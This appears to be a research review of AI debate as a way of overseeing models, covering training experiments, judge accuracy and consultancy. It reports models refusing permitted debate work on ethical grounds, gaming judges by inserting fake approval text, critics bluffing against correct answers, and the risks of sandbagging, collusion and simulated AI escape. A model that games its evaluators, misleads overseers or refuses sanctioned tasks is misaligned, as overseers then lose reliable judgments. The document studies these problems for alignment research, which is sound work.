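For example, suppose the debates that follow opening A end with confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, and those that follow opening B end with 0.5 and 0.3. Opening A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.4. The team converted the difference into a target:

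target preference for A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (A's score − B's score)))

Here the target is 89%. If B had scored 0.6, the target would be only 67%, because the judge would have found the two openings almost equally convincing. Training raises the model's chance of writing A relative to B until the shift matches the target, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point. Debaters trained on graded scores beat those trained with the standard version of this method, direct preference optimisation, which is based only on which speech did better.

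The team ran this training twice, each time adding 7,512 pairs of speeches from debates on 1,252 questions.

### A large gain in skill and a small gain in accuracy

The team tested the debaters on 433 new questions. Before self-play, the model won 31% of its debates against other versions of itself from different stages of training. Afterwards it won 67%, and it beat the version from before self-play 82.5% of the time. Each match covers both sides of a question, so these win rates don't measure how often the truthful position wins.

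In debates between equally strong debaters, judge accuracy and the truthful side's win rate rose by four percentage points, a statistically significant increase (p < 10⁻⁶). Accuracy averaged 77% across all versions of the model, and near that level a four-point rise means that the truthful side's advantage grew by about 40 rating points. Training therefore made the model much more persuasive on both sides, with a slightly larger gain when it argued for the correct answer.

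The gain also appeared on harder questions. Before self-play, the team let the model choose which answer to defend, and it chose the incorrect one about a third of the time. On those questions the judge was right in 65.7% of debates, compared with 82.5% on the others. The judge's accuracy rose with the debater's skill in both groups. This is encouraging because supervision matters most where the model would get the answer wrong.

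Trained consultants also became more convincing. The judge accepted their answers 36% of the time before training and about half the time after, but was no more accurate. After training, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words, while the consultants quoted less, though the consultants' change was barely significant. In the trained consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in its first.

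The consultants also seem to have learned what pleased one particular judge. When the team added an untrained GPT-4o as a second judge, the debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the debaters' new skills weren't just ways to please the first judge, although both judges are OpenAI models and may share some weaknesses.

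### Why did one team find a gain and the other not?

The two experiments may disagree less than they seem to, because Anthropic could have missed a four-point gain. But training also nearly doubled how much Llama 3 8B quoted from the story, while the amount Claude 2 quoted stayed roughly constant. If the truthful side benefits mainly from showing the judge more of the story, training Claude 2 would have helped that side less.

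That explanation limits what we can conclude from the positive result. The judge benefits when a weak debater learns the basic skill of quoting properly. But a model that already quotes well has to improve in other ways, and Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models might find strategies that confuse the judge.

Some models are too weak to learn from the game. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on *QuALITY* in a more complex format. One model broke a claim into smaller claims, and another estimated the probability that each was true. The second model's estimates hardly improved, and the 1-billion-parameter version of the first model hardly changed during training. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn. But their debaters often failed to produce relevant smaller claims, so the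 experiment did not test whether skill favours the truth.

### Training a proposer against a critic

The largest debate-training experiment uses a proposer and a critic, neither of which is assigned an answer to defend. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family played both roles on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and critique and judged eight times whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The judge stayed fixed during training, and the reward did not use the answer key.

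For comparison, the team trained a proposer with the same judge but no critic, and another with the answer key instead of the judge.

| Training | Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer alone | Judge | 72.6% |
| Proposer and critic | Judge | 74.7% |
| Proposer alone | Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic added two percentage points, 45% of the gap between training with the judge and training with the answer key. The team estimates a 99.9% probability that debate reached the higher peak, but concedes that this is too confident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

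The critic mattered more after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the judge gave ever higher rewards while the proposer's accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to the truth for much longer. On tasks without an answer key, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training there, so a method that holds its accuracy is more useful than the two-point difference suggests.

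Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert text into its solutions imitating the judge or an approving critic. About 90% of solutions contained such text by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer did not learn to insert such text, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

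The team also tried simpler remedies. One was to show the judge two solutions and ask for the better one, but this led to faster judge hacking than the usual method.

### What does the critic learn?

The critic learned to find real gaps in solutions, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it earned more reward by attacking them. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end.

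According to the team's account of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks in preliminary runs without a word limit, and soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. The main results all come from runs that limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Even in those runs, critics used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution. The team expects current models to hack the judge by default unless the rules restrict them.

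The team can tolerate a dishonest critic because it discards the critic after training and keeps only the proposer's first answer. The team compares the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, a critic may lie as long as the pressure makes the proposer more accurate. But the word limit that controls the lying can also stop the critic from explaining subtle errors, which are where the judge most needs help.

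A separate test shows why honest criticism is hard to train. The team kept the proposer fixed and used the answer key to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. When the team instead rewarded it for saying whether a solution was correct, it learned to do so reasonably well. The critic could therefore learn to recognise correct solutions, but had trouble convincing the judge.

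In another test, the team told the proposer to give wrong answers. It obeyed at first, but after enough training it ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This happened with and without a critic, so on these problems a correct solution was still the easier way to convince the judge. But an instruction in a prompt is a mild obstacle, and the team left harder tests, with models that have learned to mislead, for later work.

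### Better answers from a judge that rejects them

In a concurrent experiment discussed in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, answers improved while judge hacking got worse. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as both proposer and critic on MATH, a set of competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose to a level between those reached by training with the judge alone and training with an answer key. The published results come from a single run of each kind of training.

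In the version with two turns per side, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. It had also learned to agree with the proposer in its first turn and then call the solution wrong in its second, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The proposer learns from the difference in reward between correct and incorrect answers. A judge that rejects nearly everything can preserve that difference, so the proposer can still learn from it. The invented figures below assume that 80% of the proposer's answers are correct.

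| Situation | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Judge accuracy | Extra reward for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has learned to hack the judge | 90% | 30% | 86% | 60 points |
| The critic has learned to bluff | 35% | 5% | 47% | 30 points |
| The proposer has learned to bluff | 98% | 95% | 79% | 3 points |

In the second row, the judge is wrong more often than right, but the proposer still gains by being correct. In the third row, the judge looks fairly accurate only because most answers are correct, and the proposer gains almost nothing by solving the problem. The harm a hacked judge does to training therefore depends on which player hacked it, and can't be determined from judge accuracy alone.

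### Does the critic need to improve?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a form of best-of-N sampling, rather than training, to estimate how much the critic's skill contributes. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored every pairing. From these scores, the team could calculate what would happen if the critic always used the most damaging of several critiques and the proposer then chose the solution that best survived them. They could also make either player stronger without changing the other.

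When there was no critic, choosing the solutions the judge liked best lowered the proposer's accuracy on programming problems. Adding a critic removed this effect. But letting the critic choose its most damaging critique made almost no further difference on programming problems, ARC-AGI puzzles or formal proofs. A follow-up analysis posted with the results found that averaging the judge's scores over several critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest critique rarely did.

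One programming problem shows how a better critique can help the judge. A point moves at random on a tree with several arms, and the program must calculate the average number of steps it takes to visit every position. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. For two arms of length one, the formula gives six. In a weak critique, the critic also calculated six for this case but called the match accidental, and the judge then gave the proposer a 59% chance of being right. In a stronger critique, the critic calculated four and called the formula refuted, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

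The correct answer is five. The first step reaches one end. Each attempt at the other end takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. The winning critique was right that the formula fails and about where it fails, but its own arithmetic was wrong. The judge reached the correct verdict without noticing that error.

The finding that critics needn't improve conflicts with the Google DeepMind experiments, where preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without any critic. That team concluded that the proposer and critic must train together. The results probably differ because a proposer can learn to get past a fixed critic over a long training run, while choosing among at most 20 solutions gives it much less opportunity to do so. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic may help only once the proposer can exploit the original one.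 Its main experiments also covered only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit, and it considers the matter unresolved.

### What explains the different results in mathematics?

The researchers who ran the Qwen experiment attribute the bluffing to its rules, under which the critic always earns more by attacking and has the last word. But the main Google DeepMind experiment had both of these features too, and its judge did much better, so they can't explain the difference on their own.

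Length is a more likely cause. The Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens per turn, or several hundred words, while the Gemini critic was limited to 150 words. The judges also differed in strength. Llama 3.1 8B was swayed by emphatic language, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite usually worked through the solution and the critique step by step. When the Qwen team used a second copy of the debater's model as the judge, the same problem appeared, but more gradually.

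The difficulty of the problems affects how much a critic can contribute. The Google DeepMind team argues that MATH was too easy for the Qwen model, which had little left to learn about solving the problems or checking solutions. The stronger Qwen judge could classify solutions almost perfectly at the start, and training it with a critic did not produce a clearer improvement than training it without one. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding, from experiments without training, that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

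### Which studies measure the truthful side's wins?

Only the two experiments on hidden stories assign one debater a correct answer and the other an incorrect one, so only they directly measure how often the truthful side wins. The others mainly report how often the proposer's answer is correct.

| Study | Method | Main measure | Effect on how often the truth wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Training | Truthful side's win rate | No clear change |
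| Arnesen and colleagues | Training | Truthful side's win rate | Up four points |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Training | Proposer's accuracy | Judge stays reliable for longer than without a critic |
| Concurrent Qwen experiment | Training | Proposer's accuracy | Judge rejects more correct answers |
| Arcadia Alignment | Best-of-N | Proposer's accuracy | Not the focus |

The proposer's accuracy may rise for reasons unrelated to debate, such as practice at mathematics. The accuracy of the judge's verdicts is a more direct measure of whether truth wins. Once the critic attacks every solution, the truthful side is the proposer when the answer is correct and the critic when it is wrong, so the judge is right exactly when the truthful side wins.

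On that reading, the truthful side did worse after training in the Qwen experiment, even though the answers improved, because critics learned to defeat correct solutions. In the Google DeepMind experiment, it did about as well as before, with the word limit in place. Only Arnesen's team found that training widened the truthful side's advantage, and its debaters could prove to the judge that their quotes were genuine.

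## Why does the truthful side win?

The truthful side wins mostly because it has the better case, and a judge who sees both cases can usually tell which is better. Rebuttals, which the original proposal relied on, have added little so far. Developers also train these models to be honest, so the debater defending the false position may be bad at lying. This probably accounts for some of the wins, but it is hard to say how many, because nearly every model in these experiments had honesty training.

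### Seeing both cases

Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three kinds of consultancy. In single consultancy, the judge reads a case for one answer. In ensembled and double consultancy, the judge reads a case for each answer, separately in the first and together in the second, but neither side responds to the other. The table shows judge accuracy averaged over all stages of training. The last two columns split the questions by which answer the model defended when free to choose.

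| Format | All questions | Model chose the correct answer | Model chose the incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beats a single consultant by nine percentage points, and seven of those come from seeing both cases.

The figure for ensembled consultancy is the most direct evidence that the truthful side has a better case. Suppose the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 80% after hearing a consultant defend it, and gives the incorrect answer 60% after hearing a consultant defend that. The judge is wrong after the second consultancy, but averaging the two gives the correct answer (80% + 40%) / 2 = 60%, so the combined verdict is right. The combined verdict is right whenever the truthful case alone is more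 convincing than the untruthful case alone. That happened on about 72% of questions, with neither consultant responding to the other.

Only the last two points, the difference between double consultancy and debate, could come from rebuttal, and even those may have another source. The team trained separate models for one-turn debates, where neither debater can reply, and the judge was as accurate as after two turns. To the judge, a one-turn debate looks the same as a one-turn double consultancy, since both are two speeches written independently. Accuracy was the same in both at the start of training, but by halfway through, the judge did better with speeches from the model trained to debate. Training against an opponent had therefore improved the speeches without any rebuttal.

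Nearly all of debate's lead over double consultancy comes from the questions where the model chose the wrong answer (3.7 points, compared with 0.3 on the rest). If rebuttal matters in this experiment, it probably matters on those questions. But there are only about 150 of them, so the difference could be due to chance.

Seeing both cases explains most of the judge's accuracy, but not why accuracy rises as debaters grow more skilled. In double consultancy, the judge read both sides but did not become more accurate as the consultants grew more persuasive. Accuracy rose with skill only when the models had trained against an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an easy tactic, such as repeating a claim without support, looks worse next to a speech full of evidence, so it wins less often and training reinforces it less.

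### Do rebuttals change the verdict?

Longer debates have so far not produced better verdicts, although they should if the truth won by refuting lies. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds between copies of GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. The GPT-4-Turbo judge stayed accurate in longer debates, but the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge got significantly worse after the second round. Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one and found no significant effect on any type of task. Elasky and colleagues' judges rarely changed their verdicts when the rebuttals were missing.

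Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for debate, though they think training might teach models to use the later rounds better. They also suspect that rebuttals add little on *QuALITY* questions, because a good quote in the opening speech can decide the debate. On their logic puzzles, the truthful debater often found the flaw, but the judge failed to act on it. So rebuttals may fail to help because they are unnecessary, because they are poor, or because the judge can't use them, and a stronger debater would fix only the second problem.

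All of these tests used model judges, and people may benefit more from a longer exchange. Of the 16 human judges who answered the survey by Khan and colleagues, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% wanted more than three rounds. These answers are self-reports and don't measure the judges' accuracy.

One result from the same experiments does favour refutation. When GPT-4-Turbo scored drafts for best-of-N, it rated the untruthful debater's drafts as less convincing in later rounds and the truthful debater's as more convincing. Accuracy could still stay flat if later rounds mostly raise the judge's confidence in verdicts that were already correct.

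A reply can also help whoever makes it, regardless of the truth. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, when debaters took turns, the second speaker won more often than chance would explain in five of six pairings. The second speaker may have benefited because its rebuttal went unanswered, or the judge may favour the speech it read last. Kenton and colleagues found that taking turns made no significant difference to accuracy, but that doesn't rule out such a bias. If each side speaks last half the time, the bias helps the truthful side as often as it hurts it, so much of its effect cancels out in average accuracy.

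### Why did better consultants mislead the judge?

Khan and colleagues made consultants more persuasive with the same methods they used for debaters, but got the opposite result. As N rose in best-of-N sampling, consultants arguing for the incorrect answer gained more than those arguing for the correct one, and judge accuracy fell.

The team's explanation is that honesty training had left the models arguing well for correct answers and badly for incorrect ones, so selection had more to improve on the untruthful side and let the models explore deceptive approaches. Their debate data hint at the same effect, since the 16 drafts for an incorrect answer varied more in persuasiveness than the 16 for a correct one. Discarding weak drafts should therefore have helped the untruthful debater more, but in debate the truthful side's advantage grew.

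Part of the reason is that a judge can believe both consultants but not both debaters. Half of all consultants argue for the incorrect answer, so once the judge believes more than half of them, its accuracy can be at most 150% minus the share it believes. Arnesen and colleagues note that the judge in this experiment agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time, which limits its accuracy to 60% however good the evidence was. A correct consultant whom the judge already believes nine times in ten also has little room to win more often, while an incorrect consultant has much more.

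The invented figures below show how the same increase in skill can lower accuracy in one format and raise it in the other. They rest on the assumption that the verdict in a debate depends on the ratio between the two sides' odds of convincing the judge when each argues alone.

| Situation | Correct consultant believed | Incorrect consultant believed | Accuracy in consultancy | Accuracy in debate |
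|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 90% | 60% | 65% | 86% |
| Both sides' odds rise sixfold | 98% | 90% | 54% | 86% |
| Truthful side's odds rise eightfold, the other's sixfold | 99% | 90% | 54% | 89% |

In the last row, the truthful side has gained more, yet the judge in consultancy still does much worse than before. The falling trend in consultancy could come entirely from a judge who is too ready to agree, so it doesn't prove that skill favours lies.

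Arnesen and colleagues' consultancy results support this. Their fine-tuned judge agreed less readily, and its accuracy stayed flat rather than falling as consultants improved.

The way drafts were selected also suggests that the truthful side gains its advantage at the judging stage. When Khan and colleagues scored a debater's drafts, they paired each one with a placeholder for the opponent's speech in that round, a bare assertion that the opponent's answer was the best choice. Selection in the opening round was therefore almost as one-sided as in consultancy. In later rounds, the scoring model could also see the opponent's earlier speeches. The main difference between debate and consultancy was that the final judge in a debate saw a real case for the other answer.

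Double consultancy fits this account less well. The judge also saw a real case for each answer, but accuracy did not rise with the consultants' skill, possibly because training changes a model more than picking the best of 16 drafts does. Consultants trained without an opponent may have learned habits, such as repeating the same quotes, that make even a truthful case less informative.

### How often did the untruthful side give up?

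Khan and colleagues found that models arguing for the incorrect answer conceded far more often than models arguing for the correct one, even when explicitly instructed not to. Rewording a small part of the consultant's instructions led to concessions on another 3% of all questions.

Critique and refinement made the problem worse, because the critic could ask for evidence that didn't exist, and the debater would then concede. Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to improve its argument. The team told critics to give advice that helped the debater keep defending its side, and told debaters to ignore any advice that would undermine their case. For Claude 2.1, inserting a message written as if by the model, confirming which answer it would defend, also helped.

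Changing the instructions didn't overcome models' reluctance to argue for false answers on general-knowledge and mathematics questions. Such answers often need a false proof, and models would point out the error they had just introduced. A long story, by contrast, usually contains something that can be quoted in favour of a wrong answer, which is one reason the team recommends *QuALITY*. Reluctance to argue for false answers may therefore affect results from other subjects more than results from stories.

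Concessions by the untruthful side raise accuracy directly. If that side concedes one debate in ten and the truthful side wins 70% of the others, the truthful side wins 73% overall. But for concessions to explain why the advantage widened, stronger debaters would have to concede more often. Best-of-N should have the opposite effect, since the scoring model will discard drafts that concede as unpersuasive. Any increase in concessions would therefore have to come from differences between base models. GPT-4-Turbo could have conceded more often than GPT-3.5-Turbo when assigned the untruthful side, as well as being a better debater. Counting concessions for each of the 20 debaters would show whether it did.

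Two earlier results suggest that the truthful side can win even against debaters who are willing to lie. The student debaters at New York University had no honesty training like that given to models and were practiced at defending whichever side they were assigned, yet judges were right in 84% of their debates. Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to debate, rewarding it as much for winning with incorrect answers as with correct ones. That should have worn away any reluctance to lie, but the truthful side's advantage grew. Neither result is decisive, because the first doesn't compare different levels of skill and the second comes from a model that its developer had already tuned to be a helpful assistant.

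### Are models more persuasive when they believe what they argue?

A debater can sincerely believe a wrong answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* separates belief from truth by using questions with no settled answer. Most are moral dilemmas, and some are contested matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

The team asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) for their views on 300 questions, five times each. It then rephrased the questions and dropped any on which a model's view changed, which left 145. The four models debated each other on both sides of each remaining question, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners.

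All four debaters had higher Elo ratings when defending what they believed, and so did consultants. The team takes this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

But in the separate comparison, GPT-5-chat, which didn't know what each model believed, rated the arguments against the model's own beliefs as clearer and more relevant, with more evidence and more attacks on the other side. The team suggests that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, but doubts how far the comparison with people holds.

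The judge's opinions may explain both results. In simultaneous debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku judged each question 24 times, covering different debaters and both sides. It chose the same answer 84.5% of the time on average, so the arguments often made little difference. Models trained on similar text, with similar feedback, probably share many moral views. A debater defending its own belief would then usually be defending the judge's belief too, and would win without arguing any better. The team concludes that the judge's beliefs played a substantial part but didn't measure them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sincerity from the effect of agreeing with the judge.

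The models also readily abandoned their beliefs. Before some debates, the team described the judge as a person with opposing values and let the model choose a side. The models often switched to the side that person would favour, but rarely switched without the description. The description was meant only to influence their choice, as the actual judge had instructions to be objective. Honesty training evidently didn't stop these models from arguing for positions they had rejected, at least on questions of opinion. They may behave differently on questions of fact.

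If models argue more persuasively for answers they believe, some of the truthful side's advantage arises because models usually believe the correct answer. On questions that a model gets wrong, the same effect would help the false side.

### What happens when the model is sincerely wrong?

Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate. In both, a model defends the answer it would have given anyway, but it faces an opponent only in open debate. The team reused existing debates and checked which side matched the model's own answer. That answer was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions about images.

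In open consultancy, the model was about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right, so the judge caught few of its errors. In open debate, the judge caught many more, even though the debater defending the truth in those cases was arguing for an answer it didn't believe. But the judge also rejected slightly more of the model's correct answers.

Overall accuracy can hide this benefit. Suppose a model answers 88% of questions correctly. One judge accepts 95% of its correct answers and 80% of its incorrect ones, and is right 86% of the time. A second judge accepts 88% of the correct answers and 40% of the incorrect ones, and is right 85% of the time. The second judge is slightly less accurate but much better for training, because it is 48 percentage points more likely to accept a correct answer than an incorrect one, compared with 15 for the first judge. On questions with a hidden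 text, open consultancy did give higher overall accuracy than open debate.

In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, too, the truthful side won most debates (65.7%) when the model's own choice was the incorrect answer. If sincerity were the whole explanation, the truthful side should have lost most of them. It won less often than on other questions, which could be due to sincerity or to difficulty, since the questions a model gets wrong are usually harder for everyone. The measure of belief is also rough, because the team asked the model to choose which answer to defend after training it to write speeches rather than answer questions.

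### Debaters without honesty training

An experiment that would settle why the truthful side wins is to compare how its advantage changes with skill in ordinary models and in models never trained to be honest. Both groups would span a wide range of skill and debate the same questions before the same judge. If the truthful side wins because of its evidence, its advantage should start lower without honesty training but still grow with skill. If it wins because the other side lies badly, the trend should flatten or reverse in the models without honesty training.

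Both large studies from 2024 point to this gap. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models, and Kenton and colleagues would like to see their study repeated with "helpful-only" models, which developers train to follow instructions but not to be honest or harmless. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested such models across a range of debating skill. The debaters in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* all had honesty training. In August 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* still listed the effect of debate on deception and scheming as future work. It did test a proposer told to give wrong answers, but this changed only the model's instructions, not its earlier training.

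Debaters without honesty training are hard to obtain. A model trained only to predict text doesn't reliably follow the rules of a debate, so researchers have to teach it the format first. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on speeches by human debaters, and it still couldn't follow complicated instructions or argue compellingly. Speeches by honesty-trained models would be easier to collect, but a model trained on them might pick up the same reluctance to lie. Developers also rarely give outsiders access to helpful-only versions of their best models.

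A model without honesty training might also not try to win. It could argue badly on purpose when it has the correct answer, or cooperate with its opponent. Engels and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that both debaters "faithfully engage" in the debate.

The missing result matters for plans to use debate in training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines an argument that a model trained through debate could be trusted. The training would start with a pre-trained model, such as one that has only learned to predict text, and rely on the debate game to make it honest. Such a model would enter its first debates without the reluctance to lie that may have helped the truthful side in nearly every experiment so far.

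## How much depends on the judge?

The truthful side wins more often when a better judge evaluates the same debates, and with a weak enough judge it does no better than chance. Most experiments use one judge throughout, so their accuracy figures depend on that judge as much as on the debaters. The judge's prior beliefs also matter. Debate has helped people on questions they initially got wrong about half the time, while several models that already knew most of the answers gained nothing or got worse.

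### The same debates with different judges

Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge self-play debates about stories hidden from the judges. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate at every level of debater skill. It also produced wider rating gaps in the tournament, which the team took as a sign that strong judges tell good arguments from bad ones more easily.

A stronger model would also answer more questions correctly if it could read the story, so higher accuracy doesn't prove that it gets more out of the debate. To allow for this, the team calculated how much of the gap between knowing nothing and reading everything each method closes:

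share of gap closed = (accuracy with debate − accuracy alone) / (accuracy with full text − accuracy alone)

With GPT-4-Turbo's figures from the 47 questions that people also judged, debate closes (76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or 63%, of the gap, and consultancy closes 13%. Debate's lead over consultancy grew as the judge got stronger. A better judge barely improved accuracy in consultancy, and the share of the gap that consultancy closed fell. Judging skill seems to help mainly when there are two cases to compare.

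Weak judges also cope badly with long debates. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy, for example, fell after the second round. When GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters between rounds, every model judge became less accurate, while human judges did equally well with and without the questions.

### Improving a judge without replacing it

GPT-4-Turbo judged debates about four percentage points more accurately when its verdict was the majority of three votes. Additional votes didn't improve accuracy further, and in consultancy, voting lowered it slightly. This makes sense if voting cancels random mistakes but not consistent ones, since a judge misled by a consultant will probably be misled again on the next vote.

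Showing GPT-4-Turbo two to four past debates with their correct answers raised its accuracy by up to six points, but the same examples made GPT-3.5-Turbo worse. GPT-3.5-Turbo was then fine-tuned on 569 debates between people. Training it to give only the correct answer brought its accuracy level with Claude 2.1's, but training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning lowered its accuracy, possibly because it learned to copy the form of their reasoning without being able to reason that way.

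A supervisor can also discard verdicts that the judge isn't sure of. When Khan and colleagues dropped human verdicts with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those rose to 94%. This worked because people's confidence tracked their accuracy, and if anything they were underconfident. Model judges, however, were overconfident. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, yet remained more than 98% sure.

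### What happens as debaters pull ahead of the judge?

Engels and colleagues treat supervision as a game between an overseer and the model it oversees. In their debate game, one model plays both debaters, and the judge wins by picking the correct answer. The team gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater, then compared both with the model's general ability, for which they used its Chatbot Arena rating. The fitted curve is

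skill in the role = starting skill + α × (general rating − g₁)

for general ratings between g₁ and g₂. Outside that range the curve is flat. The slope α is the number of points of skill gained per point of general ability.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, ratings for judging rose with general ability while ratings for debating stayed flat. The pattern was similar for *QuALITY* stories and logic puzzles. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, both ratings were mostly flat. The team found the main result promising because it suggests that a good judge can stay effective against very persuasive debaters. They expected the debating ratings to be flat because equal improvements in two opposing debaters offset each other.

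The usual Elo formula gives the judge's chance of success from the two ratings. As an invented example, suppose a judge is right 75% of the time, which puts it 191 points ahead, and α is 0.4 for judges and zero for debaters. A judge with 400 points less general ability would lose 160 points of judging skill, and its accuracy would fall to 54%. If the debaters gained 400 points of general ability instead, the gap in general ability would widen by the same amount, but the judge's accuracy would stay at 75%.

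For a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues put the chance of successful oversight by debate at 51.7%. A judge choosing between two answers would be right 50% of the time by guessing, so debate at that gap gives the judge almost no help. The chance of success was still much higher than in their other three games, where it was 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI.

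These percentages already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The team looked for the best number of steps, up to 20. In some games, small steps help because each overseer faces a manageable opponent. They don't help in debate if the debaters' line is really flat, because the first judge finds a slightly stronger debater as hard to oversee as the strongest one. If the first judge succeeds 60% of the time and the second 70%, two steps succeed 42% of the time, compared with 60% for one step.

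### Can accuracy fall here and rise in self-play?

Accuracy can fall as the gap between debaters and judge widens and still rise in self-play, because the experiments varied different things. Khan and colleagues kept the judge fixed and made both debaters more skilled. In the fitted curves of Engels and colleagues, accuracy falls because the judge is weaker. Someone supervising ever stronger models with the same human judges is in the situation Khan and colleagues studied, provided the two debaters remain equally skilled.

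This doesn't fully resolve the disagreement. For a fixed judge, a flat line for debaters means that the judge's accuracy stays the same as debaters improve, but Khan and colleagues found that it rose. Both teams used *QuALITY*. One possible reason for the difference is that Khan and colleagues ranked debaters by how often they won debates, while Engels and colleagues ranked them by how much people liked them as chatbots. Chatbot ratings measure debating skill only roughly, which makes any trend look flatter.

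### Judges who have already made up their minds

People tend to favour evidence that fits what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias. The hidden-story experiments couldn't test for this.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used 121 fact-checked claims about COVID-19, including one that cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. The team surveyed 650 people and chose as judges 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. Each judge gave a verdict before and after a three-round exchange, during which they could ask questions. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant.

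Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both people with mainstream views and sceptics. Consultancy lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9% in the mainstream group and raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics. Debate's lead over consultancy was therefore large in the mainstream group, but small enough among sceptics to be due to chance.

Debate was less likely to correct mistaken judges who had started with more confidence. It corrected 62% of those with low confidence, 50% of those with moderate confidence, and 33% of those with high confidence. Confirmation bias would produce this pattern, but another possible reason is that the claims people are confidently wrong about are harder to explain.

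Debate also made human judges' confidence more realistic, as measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what turned out to be true. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debates but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse than if they had always said 50%.

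One weakness of the comparison with consultancy is that the debate judges were more practised and probably better. The consultancies came first, and the team then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The first verdicts in the two settings were about equally accurate, but careful reading should matter most once judges have arguments to read. The difference in judges doesn't affect the seven-point gain within the debates.

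Judge strength made no visible difference among the model judges, which is puzzling. After debates, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%. GPT-4o did better, at 78.5%, when it was told to judge as one of the human participants, with that person's background and beliefs, and the debaters knew who it was playing. It was nearly as accurate when they didn't know. The team also tested claims about climate change, but only with model judges. Debate gave steadier accuracy than consultancy, where a mistaken consultant made the judge much less accurate.

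### People and models on unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues wanted questions that had definite answers but on which people would have only weak opinions. They chose ten developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then lost interest. Someone who thinks no supersonic aircraft ever worked reliably will find the false statement more natural. About half the judges held the correct general belief and half the incorrect one.

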